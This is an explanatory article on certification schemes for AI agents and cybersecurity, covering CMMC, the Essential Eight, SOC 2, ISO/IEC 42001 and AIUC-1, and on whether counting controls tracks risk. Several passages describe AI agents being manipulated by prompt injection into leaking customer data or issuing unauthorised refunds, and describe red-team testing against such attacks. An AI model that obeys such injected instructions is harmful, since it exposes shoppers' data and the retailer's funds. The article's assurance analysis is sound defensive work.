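# Counting controls as a proxy for assurance in AI certification schemes

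## What controls, certificates and assurance levels are

A certification scheme checks whether an organisation, a product or a person meets a published list of requirements. Many schemes also give an organisation a score, a badge or a tier (a named step, such as "Level 2") based on which requirements it meets, or how many. Such grading is common in cybersecurity, and AI schemes are now adopting it. The US Department of Defense, for example, grades its suppliers under a scheme called CMMC. Buyers can easily take a higher tier to mean that an organisation is safer, but this is true only if less harm occurs when more requirements are met.

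Suppose a retailer wants to buy an AI customer-service agent, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, answers shoppers' questions, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The retailer's security team worries that the agent could leak an address, invent a refund policy or obey a shopper who tells it to ignore its instructions, so the team asks the vendor for proof that the agent is safe. The vendor sends back a list of safeguards, a certificate or two and an auditor's report. Intercom, for example, sells such an agent and lists ISO 42001, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 among its credentials in *Building trust through responsible AI*. It also holds a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

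### Controls, requirements and evidence

A control is a safeguard or procedure meant to lower a risk. The vendor's controls might include a filter that blocks card numbers in the agent's replies, a cap on refunds, multi-factor login for staff and a review before each release. The ISO 31000 guidelines on risk management define a control slightly more broadly, as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk". ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, repeats this definition with a note that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. A card-number filter that misses half the card numbers therefore still counts as one control, and someone has to find out separately how much risk it removes.

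ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", which can be detailed or general. "A human approves every refund above 100 euros" is detailed, and one control meets it. "The organisation manages the risk of harmful outputs" is general and may need a dozen controls. A count of requirements therefore depends partly on how the scheme's writers divided them. If one scheme has a single requirement on customer data and another covers the same ground with six, a vendor with the same safeguards earns one point in the first and six in the second.

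Evidence is whatever an assessor examines to decide whether the vendor meets a requirement, and it varies in strength. A written policy that staff review each release shows that the vendor intends the reviews to happen. A log of forty releases, each with a reviewer's name, shows that they do happen, though they may be perfunctory. Only a test in which somebody sends the agent hostile messages and records the replies shows an effect on the agent's behaviour. An audit, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, is the process of gathering such information and judging objectively how far the organisation fulfils the requirements. The auditor's conclusion bears on residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls have had their effect, only as far as the requirements do.

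### Who does what

ISO/IEC call an assessment first-party if the vendor does it itself, second-party if the retailer's own people do it, and third-party if somebody independent of both does it. An assessment by a consultant whom the vendor hires and controls still counts as first-party.

Certification is done by a third party. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, describes it as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, or its staff, systems or products, meets specified standards. A certificate is the resulting statement of conformity. The ISO/IEC vocabulary uses "attestation" for any such statement, including one that a company issues about itself. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for an accountant's opinion on claims that a company's management has made. A SOC 2 report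 is an attestation in this sense.

A certificate involves several parties. The scheme owner, which may be a government, a trade association or even a certification body, writes the requirements and decides what counts as passing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body, the IEC, set the requirements for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that Intercom cites. ISO does not audit or certify anybody, according to IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*. Certification bodies do that, and a firm called Schellman certified Intercom. An accreditation body checks the certification body's competence, impartiality and consistency. ANAB, the largest accreditation body in North America, accredits Schellman. The assessed company supplies the evidence, and the buyer, who usually sees none of it, relies on the outcome.

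Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), so a buyer cannot assume that anyone has checked the body that issued a certificate. (IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, was the worldwide association of accreditation bodies until it merged into a successor in 2026.) Until recently, there were also few AI-specific rules to check certification bodies against. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds such rules for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO's reason was that auditors need specialised knowledge of AI systems.

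A careful buyer also reads the scope, the range of things the statement of conformity covers. A genuine certificate for the vendor's older e-mail product has no bearing on the agent.

### What an ISO certificate and a SOC 2 report attest

An ISO certificate of this kind covers a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the idea to AI, and SAI Assurance, an Australian certification business, describes it as a way to manage AI risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". According to a summary of the rules for certifiers by BSI, the British standards body, certification demonstrates that the management system conforms to the requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's own stated policy and objectives, and has been put into effect.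 IAF and ISO have said that a certificate for ISO 9001, the much older quality management standard, does not imply that the product is superior or that it meets any standard. The same applies to ISO/IEC 42001, which is also a management-system standard. The Schwartz Reisman Institute working group warned that people frequently mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. For the retailer, the certificate is decent evidence that somebody at the vendor is responsible for asking what the agent might do wrong and does so on a schedule, but it gives no figure for how often the agent goes wrong.

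A SOC 2 report, by contrast, comes from one of the System and Organization Controls (SOC) examinations, which certified public accountants perform under standards from AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The examination produces a report and an opinion but no certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, although the Journal of Accountancy observed in 2026 that SOC reports have become "a badge of trust". Management describes its system and asserts that its controls are adequate, and the accountant examines that assertion and gives an opinion on it. In a type 1 report, the opinion covers the description and the design of the controls at one date. In a type 2 report, it also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, which Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* puts at six to eighteen months. A type 2 report also includes the auditor's tests and their results,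 according to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). From the vendor's type 1 report, the retailer would learn that a sensible release review existed on paper and in the system on 1 March. A type 2 report would also show whether the reviews took place between March and the following February.

ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is an example from an AI vendor that sells contract-management software with an "artificially intelligent contract analyst" named Leah. The report covers October 2023 to September 2024. The auditor concluded that the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company had met its service commitments, which are promises the company itself makes to customers. The opinion covers security, availability and confidentiality, but not processing integrity, the optional category closest to whether Leah reads contracts correctly.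 The auditor did not examine the controls at Microsoft Azure, which hosts the service, or those that customers must run themselves, and the opinion holds only if both sets worked.

Neither document guarantees that no incident will occur. ISO/IEC note in their definition of attestation that the assurance conveyed by a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. According to the auditor of ContractPod Technologies, controls can fail even after a clean opinion because people make mistakes, somebody may circumvent a control, conditions change, and staff may follow procedures less closely once the audit period is over. Certifiers therefore repeat parts of the assessment at intervals, which is called surveillance, and they can suspend or withdraw a certificate. The interval between visits matters more than usual for an AI agent, since the vendor may replace the underlying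 language model a week after the auditor leaves. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a study of certification in other sectors by the British government unit RTAU, reports the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where a product that changes constantly is hard to certify, and the more detailed the certification, the sooner it may expire.

### Three things that a "level" can grade

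When the vendor announces that its agent has reached "Level 3", the retailer cannot tell from the number alone what the level measures.

A level may measure extent, which is how much the vendor has put in place. Tiers that rise with the number of requirements measure extent, as do maturity models, which grade how many practices an organisation has adopted or how thoroughly. A level may instead measure strength, which is how capable an attacker or how severe a failure the system withstands. Or it may measure confidence, the degree to which the assessor's work justifies belief in the conclusion. "Assurance level" properly refers to confidence, because assurance is justified confidence that a claim about safety or security is true. Some proposals for AI assurance levels use the term differently.

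Accountants have long graded confidence separately from the merits of the thing assessed. In an examination, the type of engagement behind a SOC 2 report, the accountant does enough work to obtain reasonable assurance, which the auditors' association CAQ (2022) describes as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". In a review, the accountant does less work and obtains limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specified checks and gives no opinion or conclusion, according to GAO's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*. The vendor could commission all three on the same controls in one month, and the agent would be equally safe each time.

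Extent, strength and confidence can come apart completely. The three vendors in this table are invented, and all sell a customer-service agent.

| Vendor | Requirements satisfied | What an outsider needs to extract a shopper's data | Basis of the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 50 | One pasted paragraph of instructions | A questionnaire that the vendor filled in |
| B | 15 of 50 | No route through the agent, which cannot reach customer records | The vendor's own description |
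| C | 30 of 50 | An afternoon's work by an ordinary attacker | Six weeks of testing by an independent laboratory |

Vendor A meets 48 of the 50 requirements, but the first shopper who tries to manipulate its agent succeeds. The two requirements A misses concern how the agent handles hostile text, while the other 48, which may all be sensible, cover matters such as training, access rights and record-keeping. Vendor B has done little, but it made one design decision that removes the whole route to the data, though a buyer has only B's word for this. The assessor is very sure that Vendor C's agent is mediocre. A scheme that ranked the three by the number of requirements met would put A first. A retailer whose main fear is a data leak should prefer B, provided that somebody verifies the claim about access.

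### From a count to a risk

The table shows that a count can mislead, but not how often counts do so in practice, and a measure with exceptions may still be useful. The important question for a scheme is whether companies that satisfy more requirements generally have lower residual risk, and how much lower. Answering it requires a unit for residual risk, such as the chance that the agent causes a reportable data leak within a year. The size of the difference matters as much as whether there is one. A retailer choosing between a vendor with 40 satisfied requirements and one with 45 would pay a good deal more for the second if it halved the chance of a leak, but almost nothing extra if it lowered the chance by a hundredth.

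"More requirements, less risk" can also mean two things. It can mean that a count *predicts* risk, so that among companies as they are, those with higher counts have fewer incidents. It can also mean that raising the count *causes* risk to fall, so that a given company becomes less likely to have an incident if it satisfies more requirements while all else stays the same. With N for the count and R for residual risk, prediction concerns E[R | N = n], the average risk among companies observed to satisfy n requirements, while causation concerns E[R | do(N = n)], the average risk if somebody intervened to bring companies to n. The second expression is ambiguous because a company can go from 40 to 45 by adding an output filter and four access rules or by writing five policy documents.

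A hypothetical example shows how a certificate can identify safer vendors without making any vendor safer. Suppose there are 200 vendors, of which 100 are well run, with a 5% chance of an incident each year, and 100 are badly run, with a 20% chance. The scheme's requirements have no effect on incidents, but well-run vendors find them easier to satisfy, so 80 well-run vendors and 20 badly run ones reach the top tier. The expected number of incidents each year is 8 among the 100 top-tier vendors (4 from each group) and 17 among the other 100. A retailer that buys only from the top tier therefore faces about half the risk it would face buying from the other vendors, even though a vendor does not become safer by reaching that tier.

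The reverse can also happen. Suppose the controls halve the chance of an incident, and the vendors who adopt them are those whose agents handle payments and who attract the most attacks. These vendors would have a 30% chance of an incident without the controls and have a 15% chance with them, while vendors with harmless agents and no controls have a 10% chance. Someone comparing the two groups would find more incidents among the vendors with controls, and might conclude that the controls do nothing.

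A buyer choosing among vendors, or an insurer setting a price, can make do with prediction. A vendor deciding whether to spend money on five more requirements needs to know about causation, and so does a scheme owner or regulator who wants to make companies safer through stricter requirements. Prediction without causation can also fail once people act on it. RTAU warned that measurements in certification can create perverse incentives. In the example of the 200 vendors, if every retailer began to insist on the top tier, the badly run vendors would have reason to qualify in the cheapest way they could. Once all 200 had qualified, the expected number of incidents in the tier would be 25 a year, or 12.5%, which is the average for the whole market, and the badge would no longer help a buyer to choose.

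## How schemes turn satisfied requirements into levels

The easiest way to qualify for a tier depends on the scheme's scoring rule. If the scheme adds up satisfied requirements, a company can make up for a missing safeguard with an easier one elsewhere. It cannot do this if every requirement is mandatory, so Vendor A, which met 48 of 50 requirements, would fail such a scheme.

Cybersecurity schemes use both rules and several mixtures of them. The US defence scheme CMMC illustrates the differences well because it has a different rule at each of its three levels, although its weighted scores matter less than they first appear to.

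### Every requirement, or the lowest of eight levels

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defence contractors that hold unclassified government information that needs protection. Level 1 has the simplest rule. Under the federal regulation, published online as eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a contractor must fully implement every Level 1 requirement, and its self-assessment has a single result, met or not met. A contractor cannot pass by planning to close a gap later.

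A pass under this rule means the contractor has satisfied every item on the list. A fail is much less informative, because a contractor that lacks one item gets the same result as one that lacks all of them. A buyer therefore cannot use Level 1 to compare the firms that failed it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, last updated in November 2023) applies similar logic to a series of levels. It covers eight strategies against cyberattacks: patching applications, patching operating systems, multi-factor authentication, restricting administrators' privileges, application control (which lets only approved programs run), restricting Microsoft Office macros, hardening browsers and similar programs, and regular backups. Each strategy has requirements at Maturity Levels One, Two and Three, and an organisation with weaknesses that a Level One attacker could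 exploit is at Level Zero. The agency advises organisations to reach the same level in all eight strategies before they aim for a higher one.

The overall level is in effect the lowest of the eight strategy levels, L = min(l₁, …, l₈). An organisation at Level Three in seven strategies and Level One in backups is at Level One overall, while an organisation at Level Two throughout is at Level Two. If the agency added the levels instead, the first organisation would score 22 and the second 16. The argument for taking the minimum is that the strategies complement each other and cover different threats, so excellent patching does little for a company whose files an intruder has destroyed and whose backups do not work.

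Taking the minimum also means that it hardly matters how finely each strategy is divided. The Level One list has 48 lines, including nine on patching applications and three on application control. A plain count would give patching applications three times the weight of application control just because it is described in more detail. At Level Two, patching applications has eleven lines, and the two extra ones extend scanning and patching to less common software.

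The Essential Eight levels are meant to grade strength. Level One is aimed at attackers who use widely available tools on any victim they can find. Level Two is aimed at attackers who spend more time on a target and try to get round weak multi-factor authentication, and Level Three at adaptive attackers who may, for example, steal authentication tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate based the requirements on its own threat intelligence, incident response and penetration tests. It warns that Level Three will not stop an attacker willing to put in enough time, money and effort.

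An assessor awards Level Two by comparing the organisation with a list of requirements, which does not have to involve an attack. The inference that an organisation meeting the list can withstand a Level Two attacker rests on the expertise of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). Some requirements come close to measuring performance, such as applying critical patches to online services within 48 hours and carrying out a trial restoration of backups. In its answers to common questions about the model, ASD (2025) describes the levels more modestly, as "a high-level indication" of an organisation's cybersecurity maturity.

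Two provisions make a level harder to interpret. An organisation can reach a level with exceptions if it documents and approves them properly, and the agency suggests compensating controls to limit their effect. It also does not need an independent certificate unless a government, regulator or contract requires an outside assessment. Two organisations at Level Two may therefore differ in which exceptions they have and in whether an outsider has assessed them.

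### Points and a pass mark

CMMC Level 2 has 110 requirements in 14 families and a maximum score of 110, according to DoD CIO's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a briefing from the Defense Department's chief information officer. Depending on the case, either the contractor assesses itself or an outside assessor does so. The assessor starts from the maximum and subtracts the value of each unmet requirement:

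score = 110 − (sum of the values of all unmet requirements)

A requirement is worth five points if its absence could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if the effect would be limited or indirect. By these definitions, 42 requirements are worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one.

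The remaining three requirements are scored differently. A contractor that uses multi-factor login only for remote and privileged users loses three points, and a contractor without it loses five. A contractor also loses three points if it encrypts the data with a product not validated under the federal standard, FIPS, and five if it does not encrypt the data at all. The last requirement, an up-to-date system security plan, has no point value, because an assessor cannot complete the assessment without one. A contractor that has a plan but meets none of the other requirements would score −203.

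A contractor with gaps can still obtain a conditional status if it has a plan of action and milestones, which sets out how it will close them. Among other conditions, the score divided by the number of requirements must be at least 0.8, which means at least 88 points, according to the regulation text in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*. A contractor that misses 22 one-point items satisfies 88 requirements and scores exactly 88. A contractor that misses five five-point items satisfies 105 requirements but scores only 85. A plain count would put the second contractor far ahead, an obvious fault that the weights correct.

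A contractor also may not leave open any item worth more than one point. Snodgrass (2025), in *CMMC Update*, quotes the one exception, for encryption that is in use but lacks FIPS validation, and adds that one-point items that also belong to Level 1 may never stay open. A contractor with any forbidden gap fails automatically, whatever its total score.

The five contractors in this table are invented, and none of their one-point gaps is on the forbidden list.

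| Contractor | Gaps | Requirements met | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 22 one-point items | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| Q | Five five-point items | 105 | 85 | No |
| R | One five-point item | 109 | 105 | No |
| S | Encryption without FIPS validation and 19 one-point items | 90 | 88 | Yes |
| T | Multi-factor login for remote and privileged users only | 109 | 107 | No |

Contractor R scores far higher than P but still fails. T and S each lose three points, T for its login and S for its encryption, but only S can pass. Because both conditions apply, the difference between 5 and 3 points hardly affects who gets the status. In effect, the rule requires contractors to have every item on a list and allows up to 22 gaps among the minor items, which all count equally.

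Even this allowance is temporary, because conditional status lasts at most 180 days, according to the Federal Register, the US government's journal of new rules. The Defense Department can award a contract in that time, and the contractor reaches final status when it closes its remaining gaps. Final Level 2 status requires the full score of 110, so the score can't be used to compare contractors that have it. The score is more useful to a contractor deciding which gaps to close first.

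The all-or-nothing gate also limits the damage if the weights are wrong. The scoring section of the regulation cites no incident data for the ratio of 5 to 3 to 1, and the exact numbers seem hard to defend. A serious gap may be as bad as fifty minor ones, and then a contractor with one serious gap would be much worse off than its score of 105 suggests. But no contractor can obtain the status with such a gap open, so the error would mostly distort comparisons among contractors that have not passed.

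### What counts as satisfied

Under the eCFR text, an assessor splits each requirement into objectives and marks it as met only if the evidence satisfies all the objectives that apply, so a score of 110 does not quite mean that a contractor has 110 safeguards in place. Drafts and unapproved policies do not count as evidence. A contractor that satisfies most of the objectives for a requirement gets no partial credit, except for multi-factor login and encryption.

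In other respects the rule is more lenient. An item that does not apply counts as met. For example, separating public systems from internal networks is worth five points, and a contractor without any public systems keeps all five. This is sensible because the contractor does not face the risk, but the total then mixes risks the contractor has reduced with risks it never had. The assessor also marks a requirement as met if the contractor has described a lasting exception in its security plan, or is dealing with a temporary deficiency and can show progress. The Defense Department can also accept an alternative measure as equally effective.

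Such provisions are probably unavoidable in a scheme that requires every control to be met, because companies have old machines and unusual networks. But they move part of the judgment from the score to decisions about scope and exceptions, which a buyer who sees only the status cannot inspect.

### Plain counts and longer lists

CMMC Level 3 uses unit weighting, so each additional requirement is worth one point and the score is the number that the contractor satisfies. The regulation links this to the condition that a contractor must already have a maximum score at Level 2. The count therefore ranks only companies that have passed a demanding test, and none of them can use a Level 3 point to make up for a missing basic safeguard. However, the condition does not show that the additional requirements are equally valuable.

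BSIMM, a maturity model for how companies secure the software they write, relies on a count more directly. Assessors record which activities they observe in a company, and the number of activities is its score. This count describes reasonably well how much a company does. But two companies that each perform 40 of 100 possible activities could have none in common, and one could have chosen the 40 that matter least for its own products.

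HITRUST, an American certification organisation that began in health care, offers three assessments, e1, i1 and r2, each with more requirements than the last. A buyer who compares an e1 certificate with an r2 certificate learns that the second company has faced more requirements. How much safer this makes the company depends on what the additional requirements do, which the tier names don't indicate.

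### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. The release of 15 July 2026 supplements AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 51 requirements in force: 15 for accountability, 12 for safety, 10 for security, 8 for data and privacy, 4 for reliability and 2 for society.

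The number of requirements changes as AIUC revises the standard. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue entry for the January 2026 version, lists 49 items. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, AIUC retired two requirements by merging them into others. Each merger lowers the count by one without removing a safeguard, so a vendor that reports "51 requirements met" this year has not necessarily done more than one that reported 49 last winter.

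The unit also varies. LatticeFlow AI calls its 49 items controls, whereas AIUC calls them requirements and uses "control" for the smaller measures listed under each. AIUC divides these measures into "shoulds" and "mays", and separately classifies evidence as mandatory or supplemental. The eight requirements on data and privacy contain 27 controls (13 shoulds and 14 mays), so a vendor could describe the same work as eight items or as 27.

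The requirements differ greatly in what a vendor is expected to do. For protecting trade secrets, the only "should" item is guidance on what people must not type into an AI system, while software that detects confidential information in the agent's output is a "may" item. For preventing violations of other people's intellectual property, the only "should" item is documenting the underlying model provider's protections, such as a promise to cover legal claims. Such a promise determines who pays after a violation but does little to make one less likely.

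The requirement on unsafe tool calls is much more concrete. (A tool call is an instruction from the agent to another program, such as the retailer's payment system.) The shoulds are a limit on which tools the agent can use, with a check on what it sends to them; rate limits and transaction caps; and a log of every call. Human approval for sensitive operations is a may. For a retailer worried about refunds, this requirement probably matters more than the two on intellectual property combined, though a plain count would give it half their weight.

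In AIUC's certification process, a scoping exercise determines which requirements apply to the agent, an outside auditor assesses the applicable controls, and AIUC runs technical tests. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. It does not base the certificate on a plain count, and its description of the process contains no points or tiers. The result therefore resembles CMMC Level 1 more than a maturity score, except that the list of requirements depends on the agent. Certificates for an agent that writes code and one that answers shoppers may cover different requirements.

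### Testing the agent itself

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing. They cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations (false statements the agent presents as fact) and tool calls. The tests take place at least every three months. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry for a company that sells AI sales coaching, describes the resulting cycle as quarterly red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and annual reviews of operational, legal and technical controls.

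This is an important difference from the cybersecurity schemes above. Such tests would very likely have exposed Vendor A's weakness on the first day.

How much the tests reveal depends on their results and on how hard the testers tried. CFO Dive reported that an AI platform from the accounting firm KPMG underwent more than 900 tests for its AIUC-1 certificate, including prompt injection attacks (hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads). According to KPMG, the tests identified no critical or major vulnerabilities. If these had been 900 independent attempts to break the agent and all had failed, the true success rate for such attempts would be below about 0.33% with 95% confidence. KPMG's statement is weaker, because an agent can fail some tests without having a major vulnerability. Real attackers also adapt their messages when one does not work, so they could succeed more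 often than a fixed set of tests.

The published requirements oblige the vendor to appoint qualified testers, test regularly, record the results and track the fixes, but they set no maximum failure rate. AIUC may well refuse a certificate to an agent that performs badly, since it reviews the material before issuing one. But a buyer who wants to know whether the agent resisted, say, 99% of attacks needs the test report, because the certificate does not show this.

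Even with quarterly tests, a vendor could run a new underlying model for almost three months before an outsider tests it. AIUC-1 partly covers this by requiring internal testing before significant changes. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC went further, recommending that financial institutions reassess an AI system after a material change to its model, prompts, tools or permissions, among other things.

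### Who runs AIUC-1, and what the certificate means

AIUC writes the requirements for its own scheme, runs the recurring tests and issues the certificates. According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC's staff also do the first gap assessment with the applicant and stay involved while the applicant addresses the gaps, in a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. For ISO certificates, the organisations that certify companies are separate from the one that writes the standard.

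The outside auditor provides some separation, and the pool of auditors is growing. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced in November that it had become a fully accredited assessor. AIUC disclosed to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance, and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". A scheme where one company does most of the testing carries that risk. None of this shows that AIUC's tests are lenient, but a buyer should count the tests and the certificate as the work of one organisation.

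In the same submission, AIUC wrote that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria, and that people should not equate it with assurance. Assurance about a particular deployment, as AIUC defines it, concerns whether the controls for that use are suitably designed and work in practice. AIUC added that neither certification nor assurance guarantees safety.

AIUC illustrated the difference with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence begins with the controls, which are the list of approved tools, the transaction limits and the logs. An assessor then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions and open restricted data. The report records what the assessor found, what the vendor fixed, how the agent performed in the retest and what risk remains. The institution that uses the agent then decides whether it can accept this risk. For that decision,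 it needs evidence about one kind of failure in the configuration it will run, and the number of satisfied requirements plays no part.

### The joint offering with the accountants

In October 2026, AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced a certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

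A SOC 2 report and AIUC-1's tests complement each other reasonably well, because the report can leave out whether an AI product does its job correctly, as ContractPod Technologies' report did, and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent's behaviour. Neither involves a score.

For a buyer, the most valuable element may be the detail behind the joint certification mark, such as the auditor's test results in a type 2 SOC 2 report. Customers who mainly look for the mark will miss that detail. AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and accepting comments until mid-January, so the accountants' half of the offering may change soon after the launch.

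### ISO/IEC 42001 and the other AI schemes

ISO/IEC 42001 does not grade companies by number of controls either. Its Annex A lists reference controls for AI. A company chooses the controls it needs based on its risks and records them in a statement of applicability, where it must also justify the controls it leaves out. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different sets of controls, and a company is not penalized for excluding a control for a good reason.

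This flexibility makes sense for a standard that covers both hospitals and software startups. It also means that buyers learn little from the certificate alone about which safeguards protect a particular agent, and have to ask for the statement of applicability. Sensiba, which audits against AIUC-1 and so benefits from the comparison, adds that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure how badly an agent fails when its safeguards do not work.

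The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published a set of AI controls and runs STAR, a public registry of security assessments. A STAR level mainly reflects who did the assessment, with self-assessment at Level 1 and outside assessment at Level 2. The level is therefore closer to a grade of confidence than to a count of satisfied requirements. The registry also lists AIUC-1 certificates, such as Alpharun's. HITRUST has added a certification for the security of AI systems.

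Among the AI schemes described here, AIUC-1, the joint offering with AICPA, and ISO/IEC 42001 do not convert the number of satisfied controls into a tier, and STAR's levels do not depend on that number either. Counts are used less formally when vendors advertise how many requirements or tests they have passed, or when buyers compare vendors by how many certificates they hold. Formal counts and weighted sums are easier to find in the older cybersecurity schemes, though CMMC also sets conditions that no point total can override.

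| Scheme | Unit | Rule | Who checks | Test of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 1 | Requirement | All | The contractor | None in the scoring rule |
| CMMC Level 2 | Requirement worth 1, 3 or 5 points | All for final status; for up to 180 days, at least 88 points and almost only minor gaps | The contractor or an outside assessor | None in the scoring rule |
| CMMC Level 3 | Requirement worth 1 point | Full Level 2 score first, then a count | An outside assessor | None in the scoring rule |
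| Essential Eight | Level reached in each of eight strategies | The lowest of the eight | The organisation, unless a government, regulator or contract demands an outsider | Little, apart from items such as trial restorations of backups |
| AIUC-1 | Control, grouped under requirements | Assessment of the applicable controls, without points or tiers | An accredited auditor and AIUC | Yes, at least every three months |
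| AICPA and AIUC offering (pilot) | SOC 2 criteria and AIUC-1 controls | An opinion and a certification, without a score | Accountants for SOC 2; an auditor and AIUC for AIUC-1 | Yes, in the AIUC-1 part |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirement for the management system | Conformity, with justified exclusions from Annex A | A certification body | No test of a particular agent |

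## Theory: when a count of controls can track risk

A scheme that gives one point for each satisfied requirement, as CMMC Level 3 does, treats all its requirements as equally valuable. Whether this is reasonable depends on how controls combine to reduce risk and on how companies and attackers respond to the scheme.

### When each control removes a share of the risk

Suppose a company faces some chance of a breach each year, and each control removes a share e of whatever risk the other controls leave. If the controls work independently of each other, their effects multiply:

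residual risk = starting risk × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

Schemes add points and do not multiply them, but logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln(residual risk) = ln(starting risk) − (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = −ln(1 − eᵢ)

In this model, then, if each control earns −ln(1 − e) points, companies with more points have less risk left than others with the same starting risk. A plain count gives every control the same number of points, so it is right only if all controls are equally effective.

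If the starting risk is 20% a year, a firm with only one control that removes 60% of the risk has a residual risk of 20% × 0.4 = 8%. A firm with only nine controls that remove 5% each has a residual risk of 20% × 0.95⁹ = 12.6%. The second firm has nine times as many controls but more than one and a half times the risk. The large control is worth 0.92 points and each small one 0.05, so a firm would need 18 small controls to match it. Under CMMC's widest weights, with five points for the large control and one for each small one, the second firm would still score higher, by nine points to five.

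### Several ways in

The value of a control also depends on where a company's other controls are. Suppose attackers can reach shoppers' data either by manipulating an AI agent or by stealing a staff password. Each route has a 10% chance of leading to a breach each year, and each control halves the risk from one route and doesn't affect the other.

A firm with five controls on the agent cuts the risk on that route to 0.3% but leaves the password route at 10%, so its total risk is about 10.3%. A firm with one control on each route has a 5% risk on both, or about 9.8% in total. The second firm has slightly less risk with fewer controls, although every control is equally effective on its own route. For the first firm, a sixth control on the agent would remove less than 0.2 percentage points of risk, while a first control on passwords would remove about 5. A fixed set of weights can't account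 for this, because the same control can reduce one firm's risk substantially and barely change another's.

These figures understate the first firm's risk because they assume that attackers who fail with the agent give up. If they try passwords instead, the firm's risk could rise towards the 19% it would face with no controls. The second firm's attackers gain nothing by switching. This is a good argument for the Essential Eight's rule that the weakest strategy determines the overall level.

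### Shared failures and unequal steps

Multiplying the effects is correct only if controls fail independently. Suppose a vendor runs two filters on its agent's replies, and each misses 10% of leaks. If the misses are unrelated, only 1% of leaks get past both. But if both filters run on the same language model, both will miss leaks phrased in certain ways. If half of each filter's misses come from this shared weakness, about 5.3% of leaks get through, and a third filter of the same kind lowers the figure only to 5.0%. Controls can also fail together for simpler reasons, such as one administrator account that can switch off every safeguard.

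Controls can also depend on each other. A log of the agent's tool calls does little unless somebody reads it, so a company may gain nothing from meeting a logging requirement until it also meets a requirement to review the logs, when it may gain a great deal.

A scheme can rank companies correctly by risk without showing how much their risks differ. Its levels form an ordinal scale, like places in a race. Suppose the yearly risk of an incident is 15% at Level 1, 14% at Level 2 and 2% at Level 3. A retailer with one supplier at Level 1 and one at Level 3 should expect 0.17 incidents a year, while a retailer with two suppliers at Level 2 should expect 0.28. If the risks were instead 15%, 5% and 4%, the figures would be 0.19 and 0.10, and the second retailer would have the lower risk. Both retailers' suppliers average Level 2, so an average level means little unless somebody has measured the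 risk at each level.

### The best case for counting

Plain counts nevertheless have a serious defence, which comes from psychology. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared human judges with simple sums in which every item had the same weight. The sums also competed with regression, which estimates the best weights from data. These are the correlations between prediction and outcome for three groups of people:

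| Outcome | Judges | Equal weights | Regression, checked on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 (based on 23 students) | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time. Regression did better than equal weights only for the patients, the largest group, because weights estimated from small samples are unreliable. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 to 20 observations per item before its weights outperform equal ones on new cases. For the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2, that would require 1,650 to 2,200 contractors with known outcomes, and probably many more, because breaches are rare. If a scheme owner without such data chose unequal weights, they could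 easily predict worse than equal ones.

Scores can also remain strongly correlated when the weights are somewhat wrong. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, although the first gives double weight to Y and the second to X.

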